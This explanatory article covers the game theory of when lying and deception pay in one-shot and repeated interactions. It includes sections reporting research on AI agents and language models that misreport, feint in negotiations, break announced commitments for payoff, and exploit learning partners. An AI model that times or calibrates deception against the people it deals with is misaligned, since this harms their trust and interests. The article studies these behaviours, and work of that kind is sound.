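# Learning When to Deceive in Repeated Games

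## What is the difference between learning to lie and learning when to lie?

Research on deception in repeated games studies agents (people, firms or computer programs) who deal with the same partners many times and can sometimes gain by misleading them. Economists have built formal models of strategic communication since the early 1980s. Machine learning researchers took up the subject later, when agents that learn by trial and error began to mislead their partners without being programmed to. Unlike a lie to a stranger, which has to succeed only once, a lie to a regular partner also affects what that partner later believes and does, so deciding when to lie is a separate problem.

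### Games, strategies and learners

In game theory, a game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A payoff (or utility) is a number measuring how good an outcome is for a player. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses at random with set probabilities, as when a goalkeeper dives left six times in ten. A best response is a strategy that gives the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

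Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use a small war game in which all of these terms appear. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows its type, but its opponent does not. The defender holds its ground or retreats, and the opponent sees this before choosing whether to attack. The opponent earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The defender earns 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (holding if strong, retreating if weak). In one Nash equilibrium, the defender always holds and the opponent attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender then earns 2 by holding and would earn only 1 by retreating, because the opponent would attack. Since both types hold, the opponent does best to stay away, which is the right choice 90% of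 the time.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game over many rounds and can respond to what happened earlier. How much later rounds matter to a player depends on its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 received ten rounds from now is worth about 0.35 today if the discount factor is 0.9, but only about 0.001 if it is 0.5.

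In machine learning, a strategy is called a policy. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define a policy as the full set of an agent's decision rules, each of which gives the probability of every action given what the agent observes at that point. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. In the theory of repeated games, "learner" also has a narrower meaning, a player who uses a fixed rule to compute its next action from the history of play. An optimizer is a player who plans a whole sequence of actions against such a learner.

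### Lies and deception

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie by comparing a message's accepted meaning with the true state of the world, θ. If the accepted meaning is "the state is in the set Θ₀", the message is a lie when θ is outside Θ₀ and true when θ is inside it. It is the whole truth if Θ₀ contains only θ. A student who scored 31 out of 50 and reports "more than 20" has told the truth, but not the whole truth. Whether a message is a lie does not depend on what the speaker hopes to achieve or whether anyone believes it.

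Deception does depend on the listener. Sobel's test compares the message the speaker sent with the others available. Write μ(·|m) for the listener's beliefs after message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if some other message n would have left the true state with a positive probability, and

μ(·|m) = p · μ(·|n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1,

where ρ is a belief that gives the true state no weight at all. Message m, that is, leaves the listener with a diluted version of what n would have taught. Take a seller whose product is good or bad with equal odds. With a good product she always says "good", and with a bad one she says "good" half the time and "bad" the other half. A buyer who knows all this and hears "good" puts the chance of a good product at two thirds. If the product is in fact bad, he gives the truth a probability of one third, where the word "bad" would have made him certain.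 The seller has lied and deceived him, although he reasoned without error.

*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) defines deception differently from Sobel, measuring it against what the listener expects in equilibrium. A sender deceives only when she departs from the message her strategy prescribes, so a seller who exaggerates exactly as often as buyers expect deceives nobody. The disagreement matters more when the parties keep meeting, because a long-standing partner may know exactly how often the other lies but not which statements are lies. Sobel's definition counts those individual lies as deception.

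Neither definition settles when a computer program deceives, because it is contentious to say that a program has beliefs and intentions. Ward and colleagues (2023) start from the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold to be true. They then define belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. An agent intends an effect if it made its choice to bring about that effect, and would have chosen otherwise had the effect already been in place. In the war game, the opponent always stays away, as though every defender were strong, but would attack a defender it knew to be weak. A weak defender holds its ground to keep the opponent away, so it deceives the opponent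 without saying anything.

The same definition excludes honest accidents. A submarine crew does not deceive another crew if it truthfully reports a minefield's position but a noisy channel leaves the other crew with the wrong one, and a tennis umpire does not deceive anyone by sincerely but wrongly calling a ball in. Ward and colleagues concede that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour, which would make it difficult to measure deception in trained agents.

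Deception is intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief, with or without a lie. A lie can also fail to deceive. If Alice and Bob are outdoors at midday and Alice tells Bob that it is midnight, she has lied, but as Eilat and Neeman point out, a reasonable Bob will not change his beliefs. Puffery, the inflated sales claim that every buyer discounts, is a commercial example.

A person can deceive without lying. When the interviewer Jim Lehrer asked Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, Clinton answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." The present tense was accurate because the affair had ended, but most listeners took the sentence to mean that there had never been one. Harvard Gazette's *deceiving with the truth* (2014) presents the exchange as an example of paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues define in *Artful Paltering* as the active use of truthful statements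 to convey a mistaken impression. Actions can also deceive without being lies. A large bet on a poor hand at poker misleads the table, but Sobel does not call it a lie because a bet has no accepted meaning in ordinary language.

Breaking a commitment and profiting from a false belief are also easy to confuse with lying. Breaking a commitment means acting differently from what one publicly announced, whether or not anyone was misled or harmed. Someone who says she is going to the opera, means it, and then stays home has broken a commitment without lying. A person can also profit from a false belief he did nothing to cause, as when a dealer buys an underpriced painting from an owner who doesn't know its value. Deception can also occur without anyone being taken advantage of, as when a doctor keeps the details of a terminal diagnosis from a patient to spare him pain.

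### Timing as a policy

An agent has learned to lie when it can produce a false message that a listener will believe, and an experimenter can test this in a single round. To know when to lie, the agent needs a policy that chooses honesty or deception, or a probability of each, based on the stakes, the partner's current belief, the number of rounds left, the chance of detection and the audience.

An agent that knows how to deceive must still learn when to do it, because the same deceptive act can gain in one situation and lose in another. Suppose the war game is changed so that defenders are strong only four times in ten, and the opponent knows this. If every defender holds its ground, the opponent now does better to attack anyway. A weak defender who bluffs against that opponent earns 0, when retreating would have earned 1. The same bluff, performed equally well, gained a point in the original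 game. Language models' behavior also depends on the situation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its public announcements in one game and broke 61.9% of them in another.

Learning from reward does not automatically teach an agent when to lie either. If a lie brings an immediate reward, the agent gets a clear signal that lying worked. The losses come in later rounds, when the agent is doing something else, and it has to trace them back to the lie. Deception can also require accepting a lower payoff first, which an agent that takes the best payoff available in each round will never do. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a game in which each player has two actions. The version below replaces the paper's arbitrarily large prize with 10 and lists the optimizer's payoff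 first in each cell.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Optimizer takes | 1, slightly more than 1 | 10, 0 |

The learner follows a rule called empirical risk minimization (ERM): it plays whatever would have done best against the optimizer's past actions, and it plays Left if Left and Right are tied. Waiting always earns the optimizer 0 points, so an optimizer that considers only the current round takes every time. The learner responds with Left, and the optimizer earns 10 points over ten rounds. An optimizer that alternates, starting with a wait, earns 50. After each wait, Right has the better record, so the learner switches to it and the optimizer earns 10 points by taking. The players never exchange messages, so the optimizer needs no skill at composing falsehoods. Its whole gain comes from choosing when to break the learner's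 expectation that future play will resemble past play.

In an early experiment, trained agents learned to lie without learning when to lie. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained an agent to imitate these dialogues. They then improved it with reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitator, and by having it simulate how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidate replies before choosing one. The people in the data were generally honest, so an imitator gives a misleading line a low probability, but an agent that selects replies by expected score will use the line whenever it seems likely to earn more points.

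In one dialogue with a person, only the two hats were worth anything to the agent. It began by asking for everything except the ball, then "conceded" four books that were worth nothing to it. It ended with both hats and the full 10 points, while the person got 6. Nobody had designed this tactic. Lewis and colleagues report many such cases, but they don't say how often the agent used the tactic or measure how much it added to the agent's score.

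The agent learned to deceive, but the set-up gave it no way to learn the limits of deception. The training partner never changed, the reward covered one dialogue at a time, and no partner remembered a feint from an earlier dialogue. Training used a discount factor of 0.95, but only to give more credit to moves near the end of a dialogue. The strongest agent reached agreement in 94.4% of its dialogues with the imitator and 57.2% of those with people. Its average score against people, counting failed deals as zero, was 4.6, compared with 4.7 for the plain imitator. Lewis and colleagues attribute the lost deals to hard bargaining. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand, which worked on the imitator, but people often preferred no deal to giving in. The lost deals are therefore not evidence that people saw through the feints, but they do show that a policy can transfer poorly when its training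 partner lacks a reaction that real partners have.

### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, players can remember earlier rounds. Sobel observes that when a game has several stages, one has to judge the honesty of a statement against the history of play as well as the facts. A true statement can then be part of a deception. In a model Sobel published in 1985, a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's tells the truth early on, the receiver grows more confident that they want the same thing, and the sender later exploits that confidence. The length of the memory also matters. Some of the learners that Ahmadi and colleagues study count every past round, while others count only the most recent ones and so eventually stop counting an old deception.

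In a repeated game, deception also has consequences that arrive after the gain. Fradera, summarising the experiments on paltering for the British Psychological Society, reports that the tactic brought gains in the short term. But when participants learned the truth, they judged it as harshly as an outright lie and did not want to do business with either kind of deceiver again. A negotiator on her last deal can disregard that reaction, but for one who expects fifty more deals with the same buyer, it may outweigh anything she could win today. How much it matters depends on her discount factor and the chance that the buyer finds out.

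The opponent may also learn. The frozen imitator in the negotiation experiment gave the same kind of answer however often the agent had misled it, whereas a partner who learns adjusts after every round, partly in response to the deception. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until an opponent is willing to bet money and then plays well. Losing the early games is worth it only because it makes the opponent willing to bet, and after the shark has won once, the same opponent may refuse to bet again.

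## When does a lie pay if the players meet only once?

### One seller, one buyer, one item

The seller whose product is good or bad with equal odds now has one item to sell. After seeing it, she says "good" or "bad", and the buyer then accepts or refuses. He gains 1 from a good item and loses 2 on a bad one, while she gains 1 from any sale. Her message has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody, which game theorists call cheap talk. A buyer who knows only the odds refuses the item, because he would lose 0.5 on average by accepting.

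As before, she always calls good items good, but now she calls bad ones good with probability q, which the buyer knows. Half of all items are good and carry the label "good", and a further share of q/2 are bad and carry the same label. If he accepts everything she calls good, he can expect

½ × 1 − (q/2) × 2 = ½ − q

per item offered. He accepts "good" only if q is at most ½. (At exactly ½ he is indifferent, and the usual convention is that he accepts. A seller who wanted to be sure of him would lie very slightly less often.)

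| Chance that she calls a bad item good (q) | Chance that a "good" item is good | Buyer's reply to "good" | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | accepts | 0.5 |
| ¼ | 0.8 | accepts | 0.625 |
| ½ | 0.67 | accepts | 0.75 |
| ¾ | 0.57 | refuses | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | refuses | 0 |

Lying more often increases the seller's sales up to q = ½, but beyond that the buyer stops buying. At q = ½ the seller makes a sale 75% of the time, compared with 50% if she is honest, while the buyer's average gain per item falls from 0.5 to zero. The seller's payoff of 0.75 is her Stackelberg value, the best payoff she can get by announcing a fixed, possibly random, strategy to which the buyer best-responds.

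She gets it only if the announcement binds her. Suppose the buyer believes she will lie about half of the bad items, and accepts whatever she calls good. For each bad item, a lie earns her 1 and the truth earns her 0, so she lies about all of them and her actual q is 1. The buyer can work this out, so he refuses. Nothing in a single meeting holds her to q = ½, though her record might if the two were going to meet again.

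The result is a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Good items go unsold along with bad ones, although both sides would gain from trading the good ones. Choosing different words doesn't help the seller. If some message made a sale more likely than the others, she would send it for every item, so every message she uses must lead to the same chance of a sale. Only half the items are good, so at least one of those messages must leave the buyer too doubtful to accept. He refuses after that message, so he must refuse after the others too.

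### Shared interests and the price of lying

The seller wants a sale whatever the item is like, so her words convey nothing about it. Most speakers and listeners have more interests in common. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much more they can communicate in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the paper that founded the study of cheap talk. In their standard example, a speaker knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener chooses an action and wants it to equal t. The speaker wants it to equal t + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. An engineer is in this position with her manager when she knows what share of a fund her project needs and would like a little more.

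The engineer can't report exact figures. If the manager believed them, she would add b to each one. A coarser report can survive, though. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at x. The manager grants the average of the range, which is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". For the line to hold, an engineer who needs exactly x must be indifferent between the two grants, so her ideal, x + b, must lie halfway between them:

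x + b = x/2 + ¼, which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the line is at 0.3 and the two grants are 0.15 and 0.65. An engineer who needs 0.25 would like 0.35. The lower grant is 0.20 below her ideal and the higher one is 0.30 above it, so she truthfully says "low". As b rises to ¼, the line moves to 0 and only babbling remains. A smaller b allows finer reports. N categories are possible if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so three categories need b below 1/12, and b = 0.01 allows seven. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that when messages don't directly affect payoffs, how much they can convey depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree. Nobody in this equilibrium needs to say anything false, but the conflict makes the reports less precise.

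Lying usually has a cost, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives several reasons: an audit may expose the lie and bring a penalty, false accounts take work to prepare, and experiments suggest that people dislike lying. Suppose each lie costs the seller some amount c between 0 and 1. If the buyer always believed her, she would always lie about bad items, and if he never did, she would lose c on each lie and gain nothing. In equilibrium, both therefore act at random. She calls half of her bad items good, which leaves him indifferent between accepting and refusing, and he accepts "good" with probability c, which leaves her indifferent between lying and admitting that an item is bad. Her average payoff is c/2, since she earns an average of c on good items and, after subtracting the cost of lying, nothing on bad ones. As long as c is below 1, a higher c raises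 her payoff because the buyer accepts "good" more often. Once c exceeds 1, she never lies and earns the honest seller's 0.5.

Kartik studies the same force when the speaker's information is a point on a scale, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. In the equilibria he analyses, nearly every speaker claims to be higher on the scale than she is. The listener expects this and discounts the claims, so he isn't fooled on average, but he would also discount a truthful claim. Because the scale has a top, speakers near it can't exaggerate enough to distinguish themselves from one another. Kartik's example is a stock analyst whose bank underwrites the company he is rating. The analyst has a reason to inflate his recommendations, but accuracy brings him better pay now and a better reputation later. When lying lowers the speaker's payoff only slightly, exaggeration is extreme and many speakers make the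 same claim. As that loss grows without limit, behaviour approaches truth-telling.

Listeners who believe too much also make a one-off lie profitable. If three buyers in ten accept whatever the seller calls good, she can call everything good and sell to those three. Kartik discusses two models by other economists in which some listeners are this naive, and speakers exaggerate in equilibrium in those models too.

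### A bluff with a fixed frequency

In poker, the stakes determine how much a player can lose by bluffing. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card. The first player may bet one more chip or pass, and if he passes, the second has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call it by adding a chip, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

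Suppose the first player has passed and the second holds the jack. She can't win a comparison of cards, so if she passes she loses her one chip. If she bets, she wins one chip when he folds and loses two when he calls. Now consider the first player with a queen. He knows that she holds the jack or the king, with equal odds. Compared with folding, a call leaves him three chips better off if she is bluffing and one chip worse off if she has the king. She always bets a king. If she bets a jack with probability β, he breaks even on a call when

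3β = 1, so β = ⅓.

If she bluffed with more than a third of her jacks, he would call every time with a queen and her bluffs would lose money. If she bluffed with fewer, he would always fold the queen, and she would gain by bluffing with every jack. Only a rate of one third gives neither player a reason to change. The rate depends on the size of the bet relative to the pot. If the bet were two chips instead of one, she would bluff with half of her jacks.

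The first player calls two bets in three overall, just often enough that the second player loses one chip on average by bluffing with a jack, the same as she loses by passing. The benefit of bluffing comes when she holds the king, because an opponent who knew that she never bluffed would fold his queen to every bet.

The player bluffs at a fixed frequency but at random times. If she bluffed with every third jack, or whenever she had just lost a hand, an observant opponent could exploit the pattern. In a single hand she has no record of her opponent's play, but she doesn't need one if he plays his equilibrium strategy. She can calculate her bluffing rate from the chips on the table before she meets him. Learning about him would help only if he called too often or too seldom, and she would have to see him play earlier hands to know that.

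### Do language models lie more where lying pays?

In a one-shot game, a language model has habits from its training but no history with the other player. Experimenters can therefore change how much the model gains by lying, keep everything else the same, and see whether its lying changes.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models and preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting data. The model chooses A or B and then writes a free-form message to the other player, who chooses without having seen the model's choice. In the main condition, a game called Matching Pennies, the model earns 20 points if the two choices match, and the other player earns 20 if they differ. A model that has chosen A therefore gains if the other player thinks it chose B and so chooses A. The instructions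 tell the model to earn as many points for itself as possible and never mention deception. Taylor and Bergen counted a trial as misreporting if the message named one option and the model had chosen the other. They ran 144 trials per model in this condition and in each of four variations.

| Variation on the main game | What happens to the value of a false message | Models that misreported significantly less (of 18) |
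|---|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | There is nothing to win | 11 |
| The other player chooses before the message | The message comes too late to matter | 11 |
| Stag Hunt, in which both players do best by choosing A | The players share an interest | 4 |
| A reminder that lying is morally wrong | It stays the same | 8 |

Changing the turn order is the cleanest of these tests because it makes the message useless while keeping the payoffs the same. Eleven models misreported less after this change, and the other seven showed no significant drop, so most but not all of the models were sensitive to the value of a lie. The moral reminder eliminated misreporting in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often.

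The Stag Hunt result fits the idea of profitable lying less well. In that game, A is the better choice if both players make it, while B pays a safe amount whatever the other player does. Models announced A but chose B in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves. Choosing B does protect a player, but announcing A does not increase that player's payoff, and a partner who believes the announcement and chooses A gets nothing.

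Even the most deceptive models misreported in only about half of the Matching Pennies trials. Lying every time would work best against a listener who believes everything, but a listener who reasons well learns nothing from a message that is false half the time, as in a babbling equilibrium. Taylor and Bergen raise the possibility that the models were anticipating a rational opponent, but say that showing this would take much stronger evidence. A model that chose its messages by coin toss would also misreport about half the time.

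Models that did better on two reasoning tests also adjusted their misreporting more to the situation, and the significant correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6. Versions of Qwen and Mistral trained for reasoning misreported far more in Matching Pennies than their ordinary counterparts. The four Gemma models, which differ mainly in size, showed no consistent trend, so size alone didn't explain the pattern. Reasoning models also receive more training overall, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

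Taylor and Bergen assumed a credulous listener and did not measure whether anybody believed the messages, so the experiment shows when models misreport but not whether misreporting would have earned them anything. The results also depend on the details of the prompt. In a follow-up with Llama 3 70B, misreporting in Matching Pennies fell significantly when the prompt spelled out what the other player knew. The models' training data may also have included similar games and their textbook strategies.

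In Matching Pennies the model has already chosen when it writes its message, so a false message misstates a fact. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested public statements about a choice the model has yet to make. They put nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, into six one-shot games for three to five players. Three games offer two actions and three offer six. The researchers assigned the players' public announcements, covering every strategically distinct combination, then told the model what it and the others had announced and asked what it would actually do. They told the model to maximise its payout, sampled five answers per scenario and took the most common one.

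The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The design produces a high rate even for a player with no preference for breaking promises. A player that ignored its own announcement and picked the best reply to everyone else's would depart from the announcement half the time in a two-action game and five times in six in a six-action game, or in 66.7% of scenarios averaged over the six games. GPT-5-mini had the same average, with 50% in every two-action game and 83% in every six-action game. Its results show no sign that its own announcements affected its choices.

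Shi and colleagues also sorted departures from promises by who gained, assuming the other players kept their word. Models took profitable departures 72.9% of the time when these didn't hurt the group, and 38.4% of the time when they did. Shi and colleagues infer that most models are less willing to gain at others' expense. But part of the gap arises because one scenario can offer both kinds of departure. In the Weakest Link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player who has promised more than that minimum gains by cutting back to it, which harms nobody. Cutting back further harms everyone, and although it can still earn the player more than keeping the promise, it earns less than stopping at the minimum. A purely selfish player would therefore choose the harmless cut and appear considerate.

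The Public Goods game removes this ambiguity. Players contribute tokens to a pool, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. Each token returns at most half a token to the player who contributed it, so a player who profits by breaking a promise always hurts the group. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their promise in every scenario where they had promised to contribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in just over half of them, and Qwen3-30B never did.

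Other departures didn't follow the payoffs. In the El Farol game, a player gains by going to a bar only if fewer than half of the players go. With three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every scenario, and half of those reversals would have lost it points if the others had done what they announced. GPT-5 reversed only where it would gain. One weakness of this measure is that announcements in these games are cheap talk, so a strategic player has little reason to trust them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a player who promises to volunteer and then backs out may be gambling that someone else will step in.

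GPT-5.1 also rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and judged that, for most models, most of it showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The paper describes the typical failure as unreflective pursuit of payoff. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and the models had not chosen the announcements they broke.

Because the researchers wrote the announcements, the experiment can measure broken commitments but not lies. A lie would require the model to announce something it didn't intend to do. Shi (2026) defends this choice in *The Structure of Deception*, arguing that a model writing its own announcements would use two abilities at once, deciding what to promise and deciding whether to keep the promise. In their repeated-game experiments, Shi and colleagues recorded each model's private plan before its public announcement, which lets them distinguish a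 false promise from a change of mind.

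## When does a lie pay if the players will meet again?

### A buyer who never comes back

Suppose the seller now meets the same buyer in every round, each time with a new item that is equally likely to be good or bad. He believes her until he catches her in a lie, and after that he never buys from her again. An honest seller earns 1 from a sale whenever the item is good, so she averages 0.5 a round. When the item is bad, telling the truth earns her nothing that round but preserves her future income, while lying earns her 1 that round and ends all later sales.

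With a discount factor of δ, the income she puts at risk is worth

0.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.5δ/(1 − δ).

If he is certain to find out, the seller gains from a lie only when this sum is less than 1, which happens when her discount factor is below 2/3. At a discount factor of 0.5, all her future honest sales are worth half a sale today, so she lies about the first bad item. At 0.9 they are worth 4.5 sales, and she tells the truth. When good items are rarer, she must be more patient to stay honest, because she has fewer future sales to lose. *Honestly Dishonest* (Best and Quigley, 2016) analyses a similar game in which a construction firm recommends projects to a succession of mayors and only a third of the projects are good. Honesty in that game requires a discount factor above 3/4.

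By the same calculation, if the current sale is worth more than 4.5 ordinary ones, a patient seller with a discount factor of 0.9 profits from a lie even when the buyer is certain to detect it. She can therefore tell the truth about dozens of ordinary items and still lie about one worth five times as much. Her record gives the buyer little protection, because honesty about the ordinary items was in her interest anyway.

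The buyer doesn't need a permanent boycott to deter ordinary lies. With a discount factor of 0.9, a three-round boycott loses the seller 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 1.22, in honest sales, which is more than the 1 she gains by lying. A two-round boycott loses her only 0.86, which is too little to deter her. The buyer needs a longer boycott when she would gain more from a lie.

Buyers don't catch every lie, however. A fault may show up years later, or the buyer may blame his own handling. If he detects each lie with probability d and otherwise keeps trusting the seller, a lie costs her, on average, only d times her future income.

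| Chance of detection (d) | Discount factor needed to deter an ordinary lie | Stake above which a lie pays, at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 4.5 ordinary sales |
| ½ | 0.80 | 2.25 |
| ¼ | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 1/10 | 0.95 | she lies even for an ordinary sale |

At 0.9, ordinary lies become profitable when the chance of detection falls below 22%. But a buyer who knows he would rarely catch the seller lying can work out that she will call every item good, so he has no reason to believe her. She would then earn more if her lies were easier to detect.

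### A known last round

Now suppose both players know they will meet exactly ten times. In round ten the seller has no later sales to protect, so she calls every item good. The buyer expects this and refuses to buy. Since she will sell nothing in round ten whatever she does in round nine, she has no reason to be honest in round nine either, and he refuses again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never trade, although ten rounds of honesty would have earned each of them 5 on average. Game theorists know this kind of unravelling from the chainstore paradox, which opens *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005), a textbook chapter on repeated games.

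The trouble comes from knowing which round is the last. If there is a 90% chance of another meeting after every round, the players never know that they are in the final round, and a seller who cares equally about all rounds acts as if her discount factor were 0.9. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, point out that political actors may know that a game must end without knowing how many moves they have left, and that a model can allow for this by making the number of moves random.

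Unravelling also requires a buyer who reasons back from the last round. If the buyer simply trusted the seller until her first lie, the seller would tell the truth for at least the first eight of the ten rounds, because an early lie would cost her more than it earned.

### A seller who may be honest

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the sender mentioned earlier, who first earns the receiver's trust and later exploits it. The receiver doesn't know whether she is a friend, who wants what he wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, so he judges her by her record. In this literature, a sender's reputation is what others believe about her type or future conduct because of what she has done before.

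A two-round version of the seller's game is simpler than Sobel's model but shows the same mechanism. The buyer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the seller always tells the truth. Otherwise, she is strategic and cares only about her earnings. For both players, payoffs in the second round are three times as large as in the first, and neither player discounts the future.

The second round is the last, so a strategic seller no longer needs to protect her reputation and calls every item good. The chance that a bad item gets the label "good" is therefore the chance that she is strategic. As in the one-round game, the buyer accepts only if that chance is at most ½, so by then his belief that she is honest must be at least ½. He would refuse at his starting belief of 0.3, so a strategic seller can make a sale in the second round only if she raises that belief in the first.

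Calling a good item good doesn't improve it, because both types of seller would do so. She has to admit that an item is bad, which costs her a sale. An honest seller always admits it. Suppose a strategic one admits it with probability t. After an admission, the buyer's belief that she is honest becomes

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7t),

which equals ½ when t = 3/7.

No other value of t is stable. If strategic sellers admitted bad items more often, an admission would leave the buyer's belief below ½, so he would refuse in the second round and the seller would gain nothing by admitting. If they admitted bad items less often, an admission would raise his belief above ½ and he would be certain to accept. An admission would then be worth 3 to the seller, against at most 1 for a lie, so she would want to admit bad items every time.

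The buyer's replies must also be consistent with the equilibrium. In the first round, the seller labels a bad item "good" with overall probability 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. This is below the limit of ½ from the one-round game, so the buyer accepts and gains 0.1 on average. A first-round lie therefore earns the seller 1, but it exposes her and she sells nothing afterwards. An admission earns her nothing at first, then 3 times the probability that the buyer accepts later. She is willing to do either only if that probability is ⅓. After an admission, the buyer's belief is exactly ½, which makes him indifferent and so willing to accept a third of the time.

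| First round | Buyer's belief that she is honest | His reply to "good" in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Good item, which she calls good | 0.3 | refuses |
| Bad item, which she calls bad | 0.5 | accepts with probability ⅓ |
| Bad item, which she calls good | 0 | refuses |

A strategic seller with a bad item therefore tells the truth three times in seven, only so that the buyer may believe her when more is at stake. If the second round were worth six times the first, she would tell the truth just as often, but the buyer would accept only a sixth of the time. In this example, the higher stake makes the buyer more cautious and leaves the seller no better off.

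So a little doubt about the seller's type is enough to stop honesty from unravelling completely. Sobel concludes that reputation can support long-term arrangements without binding contracts, and describes when someone gains by exploiting a good reputation. Both conclusions come from the same calculation, so a good record is weaker evidence of good motives than it appears to be.

### Can a record replace a binding announcement?

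In the one-round game, the seller would earn her Stackelberg value of 0.75 if she could commit to lying about exactly half of her bad items. A long record of items and statements can't replace that commitment if she faces a succession of buyers who each buy once, see the whole record, and know that she is purely strategic. Best and Quigley prove that under these conditions, in games like this one, she can't average more than honesty would earn her, however patient she is.

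They argue that buyers will accept only if the seller sometimes admits that an item is bad and sometimes lies about it. She will randomise in this way only if the truth and the lie are worth the same to her in total, so every lie must bring a later punishment that cancels the gain. If she happens to tell the truth every time, she never sells a bad item, so she can't average more than 0.5 a round. Because she was indifferent at every choice, her total payoff is the same on any other path, and the same limit applies.

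Lies can still occur in such an equilibrium. Best and Quigley describe cycles in which everyone ignores the sender for a time after a lie, then trusts the sender again. In their construction example, the firm earns as much over a full cycle as it would by being honest, while the mayors lose the entire benefit of honest advice.

Best and Quigley's remedy uses a coin under a cup. Before each round, the seller shakes the cup, looks at the coin and leaves it covered. She may call a bad item good only if the coin shows heads. After deciding, the buyer lifts the cup and records the result, so later buyers can tell a permitted lie from a forbidden one. They punish only forbidden lies, so a patient seller never tells one. She earns 0.75 a round, and the buyers' average gain drops to zero. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that revealing the coin truthfully is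 against the seller's interest, so the scheme requires the commitment it was meant to replace. Best and Quigley suggest that a cryptographic record could provide that commitment.

A sender may also get past the limit when receivers are unsure of its type. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) study a sender who may be either strategic or a type that lies about unfavourable facts at a fixed, moderate rate. Receivers would follow this type's advice if they knew they were facing it. A strategic sender can build a reputation for being this partly honest type. If the type lies nearly as often as receivers will tolerate, a sufficiently patient sender earns almost as much as it would with a binding announcement.

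Over most of the range of possible reputations, the sender randomises between honesty and lying, and it generally becomes less likely to tell the truth as its reputation improves. When its reputation is very high, building it further adds so little that the sender lies every time the facts are unfavourable, and the receiver still follows the advice. Mathevet and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms relax their standards at the height of their popularity. However, for any given degree of patience, the strategic sender does poorly if the partly honest type it imitates is too close to the ideal liar, unless its reputation is already extremely high.

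Both the coin and the partly honest type supply some commitment from outside. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, asks what a sender can achieve when everybody knows she would mislead them if they believed her. Each lie has a psychological cost to her that is smaller than the value of a sale, and only she knows how large it is. A sender with a low cost gains by behaving like one with a high cost, whom receivers trust more.

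Pei's earlier draft contains a formula for how much a sender can gain when receivers don't know her cost of lying. Suppose a third of the items are good and lying costs her nothing. She would earn 0.33 a round by being honest and 0.67 with a binding announcement. If receivers think her cost could be as high as half the value of a sale, she can earn up to about 0.53 when she is patient. As the highest cost they think possible approaches the value of a sale, the most she can earn approaches 0.67. A sender who has the highest cost gains nothing from keeping it secret, because she has no more trustworthy type to imitate.

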